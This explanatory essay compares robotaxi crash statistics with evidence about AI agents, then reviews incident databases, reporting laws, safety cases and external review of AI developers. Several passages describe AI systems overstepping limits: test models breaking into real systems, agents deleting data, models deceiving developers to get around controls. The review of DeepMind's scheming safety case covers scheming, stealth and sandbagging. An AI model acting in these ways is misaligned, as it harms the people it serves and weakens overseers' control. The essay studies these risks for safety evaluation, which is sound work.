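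Of the 64 Waymos in the Institute's crashes, 31 were empty and so had nobody inside to injure. Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the difference, though they probably explain some of it.

Another objection is that much of the data comes from Waymo. Federal rules require it to report crashes, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the Institute had to use that mileage too. Teoh and Kidd had also co-written guidelines for such comparisons with Waymo's researchers, so their study is not fully independent. Waymo also decides what its data page emphasises, and in June 2025 it narrowed the page to the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). It argues that these matter most and are easier to compare fairly, and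 it still offers figures for milder crashes as a download. It also identifies each crash so that outsiders can check its count against federal records.

Outsiders cannot check the mileage in the same way, but a modest error would barely change the result. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10 per cent, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80 per cent instead of 82. Its crash rate would match the benchmark only if it had overstated its miles more than fivefold.

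The crash descriptions are also consistent with a low rate of serious mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo that hit another vehicle or a pedestrian and was plausibly partly responsible. In that crash, the Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. However, most of these descriptions come from Waymo itself.

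The crash record also reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, and a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from the car. The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning. It is therefore fair to measure the crash rate with that assistance included, but the rate can't show how the cars would perform with fewer or busier assistants.

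### Harm without a collision

A robotaxi can do harm without hitting anything. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* mentions a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. The same is true of the delays during San Francisco's power cut, when stopped Waymos held up an ambulance and fire engines.

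Waymo's comparison leaves out even some collisions. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and the car stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to the government, but its comparison covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This exclusion keeps the comparison consistent, but it also omits a kind of harm that an overcautious car may be especially likely to cause.

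### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. The Institute's figures allow a rough estimate. Human drivers in its four areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, so over Waymo's distance one would expect about

271.3 million × 4,895 / 222 billion ≈ 6

News reports describe two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and one in Tempe in September 2025. NBC Bay Area described the San Francisco crash as the first fatal one involving a driverless car. In the Tempe crash, Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then struck the rider and fled.

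Two deaths against an expected six is a reduction of 67 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a 96 per cent reduction to a 20 per cent increase. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 per cent of the time. A third would have cut the estimated reduction to 50 per cent. Both crashes should also fall within Waymo's category of serious injury or worse, which contains only three crashes, so the 95 per cent reduction in that category does not necessarily apply to deaths.

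Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused would make its record look better. If there were none in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Human drivers had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, but that figure includes crashes they did not cause, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

The count has since grown. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes an August 2026 crash in Dallas in which an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour before he hit its side. Dallas is not among the cities in Waymo's comparison. In November, a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo in Phoenix and suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis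 stopped at an intersection*.

### Faults that every car shares

These calculations treat each mile as an independent trial, which is reasonable for a mistake that depends on the traffic around one car but not for a fault that affects every car on the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) estimates that 3,067 Waymo cars shared one generation of the driving system in January 2026.

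For a fault that they all share, the whole fleet is a single system, so the relevant exposure is time. Waymo has offered public driverless rides for about six years. If no fleet-wide disaster has happened in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3 / 6 years = 0.5 a year

or one every two years. Putting twice as many cars on the road would double the mileage without improving this bound, and it would raise the number of cars that a shared fault could affect. Even six years is generous, because the software has changed repeatedly. More than half of the 271.3 million miles date from after September 2025, so the older miles are evidence about older versions.

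At the beginning of April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down all at once in Wuhan and stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had announced in February that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so outsiders cannot calculate the service's usual crash rate or the harm done that day.

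### Agents have incidents but no mileage

The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's incident monitor collect reports of harm from AI. In June 2026 the first two held 1,505 and 2,249 records, according to Wang and colleagues, who drew their 695 agent incidents from them. Researchers can use such collections to learn how agents fail, but can learn little from them about how often agents fail.

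The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. The six test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems could count as six incidents, or as three, because they affected three organisations. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* puts them all in one record, with a summary and classification written by an AI system. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) combines injuries to test drivers, disruption to emergency services and a fatal collision. By contrast, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* covers a single collision, in which a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo in Atlanta. Adding up records from such different collections would produce a meaningless total.

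The collections also miss a lot. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AI Incident Database records with "agent" in their titles, and only six incidents were in both. The method for counting fish that researchers applied to hazard lists gives a rough total of

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

incidents, of which the two collections together had 30. The true number is probably higher, because both collections rely on press reports and will tend to find the same well-publicised cases. A matching record under a different title would push the estimate the other way. In any case, the method can say nothing about incidents that no journalist could have found.

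Even a complete count would not reveal whether agents were becoming safer. Suppose a collection has 100 reports of agents deleting data in one year and 200 in the next. In the first year, agents carried out 10 million tasks and the press reported one deletion in five, so there were really 500 deletions, or 50 per million tasks. The second year could have looked like any of these:

| Tasks in the second year | Share of deletions reported | Actual deletions | Deletions per million tasks |
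|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 15 million | 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 67 |
| 40 million | 1 in 20 | 4,000 | 100 |

The same 200 reports are consistent with a rate that has halved, risen by a third or doubled. A doubled rate could easily produce only that many reports if journalists lost interest once deletions had become familiar. Waymo's crash counts would be just as hard to interpret if it didn't publish its mileage, since a growing fleet can have more crashes even when each car is getting safer.

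### Which failures reach the news

Press coverage also distorts the mix of incidents. Suppose agents cause 10 deletions that ruin a company and 10,000 that staff reverse within an hour. If journalists report half of the ruinous deletions and one in 1,000 of the others, a collection of press reports will contain five ruinous deletions and ten reversed ones. A reader would conclude that a third of deletions are ruinous, when the real share is about one in 1,000.

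Records of the worst robotaxi crashes are probably nearly complete. Teoh and colleagues assumed that their data included every fatal crash because the media would have noticed any others. Agent failures can more easily go unreported, because a company whose agent corrupts its accounts may tell no one or may not notice. Wang and colleagues note that reports rarely record whether an agent needed approval, worked in the background or had broad permissions. Without those details, a collection of reports can't show which safeguards would have helped.

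### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. When the Waymo passed the school bus in Austin, no child was in its way, so the event does not appear in any count of crashes or injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the city's school district had documented 19 such cases by November 2025. The passes continued after several attempts to correct the problem, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. Before a child was hurt at a bus stop, reports of these near misses revealed a weakness in software that thousands of cars shared.

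Near misses, like accidents, need a careful definition and a comparison. An expert quoted by KQED looked into the Austin cases and thought the Waymos were not entirely to blame in all of them. Six vehicles in total passed the bus on 12 January, including a car following the Waymo. The 19 cases can't show whether Waymos pass stopped buses more often than human drivers do unless we also know how often each encounters one.

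For agents, near misses would include dangerous commands that a filter blocked and deletions that staff reversed. Suppose a company's agent attempts 2,000 wrong deletions in a million tasks. A filter blocks 1,900, and staff restore the data after the other 100. The company loses no data permanently, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 losses per million tasks. Including the near misses gives the same bound. The company needed its backups 100 times per million tasks, and 100 successful restores imply a failure rate of at most 3 per cent, which multiply to at most 3 losses per million.

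Near misses therefore show what the agent's safety depends on, but they do not prove that the agent is any safer. If the backups stopped working, the company could expect about 100 permanent losses a year, which nobody could have predicted from a record of zero losses. An increase from 100 restores a year to 300 would also be a warning while there was still time to act.

### What reporting duties will add

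Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report robotaxi crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The IIHS study could not have been done without these reports, but it covers only Waymo's crash rate because other companies publish few or no mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues also found duplicate reports, vague descriptions of damage and some accounts that companies had fully redacted. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal reporting system. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so the rule change will account for part of any later fall in reports.

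New laws extend compulsory reporting to AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models, and it sets a much lower threshold of harm for reporting. These laws should reveal some cases that companies would otherwise have kept private.

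The American laws will still not cover most of the agent failures described so far. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that follow a loss of control or the theft of a model. The PocketOS deletion would not have qualified, because it injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars. Anthropic's six test runs probably would not have qualified either. The definition also includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state will publish only anonymous summaries of the reports, so outside researchers may not be able to match them with cases in the public collections.

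The European threshold should produce many more reports, but it too depends on harm, so most blocked commands and successful restores will stay in companies' own logs. None of the three laws requires developers to publish how many tasks their agents carry out. Teoh and colleagues want robotaxi companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising. The equivalent for agents would be a monthly count of tasks, broken down by what the agent had permission to change and whether a person approved its actions. The breakdown matters because tasks vary more than miles do, and a million edits to draft documents provide very little evidence about the risk of letting an agent delete a database.

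## How is the evidence weighed in a decision to deploy?

Hazard analyses, tests and operating records all leave gaps, but a company or regulator still has to decide whether to deploy a system. In several industries the developer must first write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

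A safety case consists of a main claim about the whole system, smaller claims that each have their own evidence, and an argument for why the smaller claims together would make the main claim true. A good case also specifies when it stops being valid. AI developers sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for using test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test can't establish this without an explanation of why a system that fails the test could not attack in some other way.

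### A safety case for the database agent

Suppose the company expects its database agent to carry out 10,000 tasks a year, and claims that the chance of permanently losing customer records through the agent's mistakes is below 1 in 100 a year. Such a loss requires three things. The agent attempts a wrong deletion, a separate checking program lets it through, and staff can't recover the data, either because the restore fails or because nobody notices the mistake before the last good backup expires after thirty days. The case might look like this:

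| Claim | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a wrong deletion in at most 1 task in 1,000 | 3,000 realistic test tasks without one | The model, its instructions or its tools change |
| The checking program lets through at most 1 wrong deletion in 100 | 300 staged wrong deletions, all blocked | Someone changes the program, or the agent gains a new credential |
| A restore fails at most 1 time in 20 | 60 practice restores, all successful | A practice restore fails, or staff stop practising |
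| Staff notice a wrong deletion within thirty days | A manager's belief that customers would complain | The company keeps its backups for a shorter time |

The first three limits come from the rule of three. By the first two claims, the number of wrong deletions that get through each year is at most

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1

If staff always notice in time, only a failed restore can make the loss permanent. The yearly chance is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200, and the top claim holds. If they never notice in time, the chance is about 1 in 10, ten times what the company claimed. The top claim therefore depends on the fourth claim, that staff will notice in time, which has almost no evidence behind it. Running another 3,000 tests on the agent would help little. Keeping some backups for a year would help more, because customers would have much longer to complain.

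The calculation also treats the claims as independent. If everyone involved counts customers who are owed refunds as "inactive", the same wrong deletion could get past the tests, the checking program and the staff. A reviewer should therefore look for shared misunderstandings before checking the arithmetic.

### When is a system safe enough?

The company chose its own limit of 1 in 100. Regulators use several standards, and these can give different answers about the same system.

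One approach is to set a fixed probability target, like aviation's one in a billion. The European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

British safety law instead requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. In a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. This standard has no fixed end point because precautions can become cheaper over time.

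A third standard asks whether the system does less harm than the people it would replace.

Suppose a driverless fleet would take over 10 billion miles of driving a year. At the American death rate of 2013, human drivers would have about 110 deaths over that distance. The fleet would have 20 in ordinary crashes, but each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty update makes every car fail at once and kills 5,000 people. Its expected toll is

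20 + 0.001 × 5,000 = 25 deaths a year

| Standard | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than human drivers | Deploy, because 25 is less than 110 |
| One death per 10 million hours | Deploy, because the target allows 40 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Deploy only after adding any precaution that is worth its cost |
| Failures that kill over 100 people at most once in 100,000 years | Do not deploy, because such a failure is 100 times too likely |

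The second row assumes an average speed of 25 miles per hour, which gives 400 million hours a year. The third row assumes the operator could update its cars in ten groups, at a cost of $20 million a year, so that a faulty update would kill 500 people instead of 5,000. This would save 4.5 lives a year on average, at about $4.4 million each. American transport officials value preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the operator would have to update in groups. The fleet would still fail the last standard, an invented limit that follows aviation's practice of treating each class of failure separately.

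The last standard is expensive, because keeping the fleet off the road would cost 85 lives in an average year. But the case for deployment depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The fleet saves lives on average only if the yearly chance of a mass failure is below

(110 − 20) / 5,000 = 0.018

or about 1 in 56. Waymo's six years without a fleet-wide disaster rule out only rates above one every two years. Updating in groups helps here too, because if the worst failure kills 500 people, the fleet is still better than human drivers at any yearly chance below about 1 in 6. When a probability is this uncertain, it is safer to limit the size of the failure than to argue about how likely it is.

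### UL 4600 and the UN regulation

The American standard UL 4600 applies the safety case to products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition added driverless lorries in March 2023. The standard requires a case to address topics such as risk analysis, testing and the lack of a human driver to deal with faults, but UL says it sets no pass or fail criteria for safety. According to the standard's scope description in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, its requirements are necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

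Much therefore depends on who assesses the case. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the first edition of the standard let a company use its own employee as the independent assessor, although Koopman, who helped write the standard, encouraged companies to use an outside firm. A company that complied received no certificate and did not have to tell anyone. The second edition gave the independent assessor a larger role.

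On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, let auditors examine how they manage safety, show that their simulations and tests are credible, and report serious events once the vehicles are in use. The drafters relied more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the forum's records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

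The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Countries voted on two versions under two treaties. Members of the first treaty, which dates from 1958, accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will take effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the second treaty, which does not require countries to accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in Germany would not automatically be legal in California. CTV News reports that the major car markets all supported the rules, which makes a successful objection unlikely.

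The UN rules require a driverless system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but harder to measure, because nobody records how often careful drivers crash. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers should explain how they interpret the phrase, in guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Some might compare their system with a model of a reference driver, while others might define careful behaviour directly. Manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with cars that are not equally safe.

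### A published safety case for an AI model

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both situational awareness (enough knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

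Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, but they found serious gaps:

- The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.
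- It covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It did not say what evidence would make it lapse, although developers want to improve some of the abilities it depends on the model lacking, because they make products more useful.

The reviewers also challenged the first step of Google DeepMind's argument, which was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues pointed to the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's runaway trades, in which nobody needed stealth because ordinary controls failed. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, but CrowdStrike's faulty update cost far more than $1 billion. These cases show that one change through a privileged channel can do severe harm before anyone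 intervenes. Both were accidents, though, so they don't show how much stealth deliberate sabotage would take.

On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities during testing, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

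The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it only as research. Some of the gaps would matter less in a research paper, but a company that relied on the document to release a model would have to fill them.

### Bias, paperwork and invented numbers

A developer that writes its own safety case usually wants to deploy the system, and may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. The usual remedy is to have someone argue that it is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy by writing three "counter-cases" against the most important parts of the safety case. In one, they challenged the comparison between AI and human employees, citing the speed of AI, the errors that copies share and the amount of work people would have to review. The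 reviewers also recommend forming an independent view of how harm could arise before reading the developer's.

A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of the Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently compiled a safety case for the aircraft. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that this work should have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. Independent review did not correct these failings, because the adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without properly checking it.

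Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change how people thought about them, but the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues favour a more demanding remedy, in which developers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, whereas safety cases for AI models mostly report that tests of the finished model found nothing dangerous. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

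Invented probabilities are harder to correct. A case can look rigorous because it multiplies several numbers, even if one of them is a guess. Barrett and colleagues considered scoring the strength of each piece of evidence numerically but decided against it, because the inputs would have been too subjective and the evidence overlapped. They used five verbal grades instead, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise made them think carefully, but its results were not directly useful. Verbal grades avoid false precision but can't show whether a risk meets a numerical limit. Another approach is to work out how large the unknown probability could be before the decision changed, as in the fleet example, and then check whether any evidence rules out a value that high.

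Evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues recommend a "reliability case" that specifies which changes require renewing it, such as a new model, a new collection of documents or a changed tool. The company with the database agent would then have to repeat its 3,000 test tasks whenever it replaced the model, but could keep its evidence about restores. Outside review is harder to keep up to date. Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026, after Google had released Gemini 3. If a review takes three months and a developer replaces its model every three months, each model will have been replaced by the time its review is finished.

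### Who checks, and who can say no

Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases, and METR reviews them. METR (2026) reviewed the original and revised versions of the February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and had an unredacted copy of that report. Another report covered the risk of models automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. It also questioned the reliability of the kind of survey Anthropic had used as evidence. Both the report and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

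Since October 2026, six assessors from METR have worked inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

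OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the findings concerned a model OpenAI was about to release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why assessors want this access. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release. They could not have caught the failure in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from such arrangements, but its argument is sound, and early results suggest that access helps. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety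 organisation, had in three weeks found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The comparison with bank inspectors is therefore weak on the most important point, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's right to publish is still valuable, because a public warning could embarrass a company or prompt a regulator to act, but it doesn't let METR stop a release.

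Regulators have more power over driverless cars than over AI models. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a driverless vehicle. The approval authority uses spot checks and tests to verify that the company has built what its safety argument describes, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety afterwards. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

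General-purpose AI models need no such approval in Europe. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can usually act against a dangerous model only after its release.

Three proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, the news site Transformer reported in December 2026. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None is law, so American developers still decide for themselves whether their safety cases are good enough.
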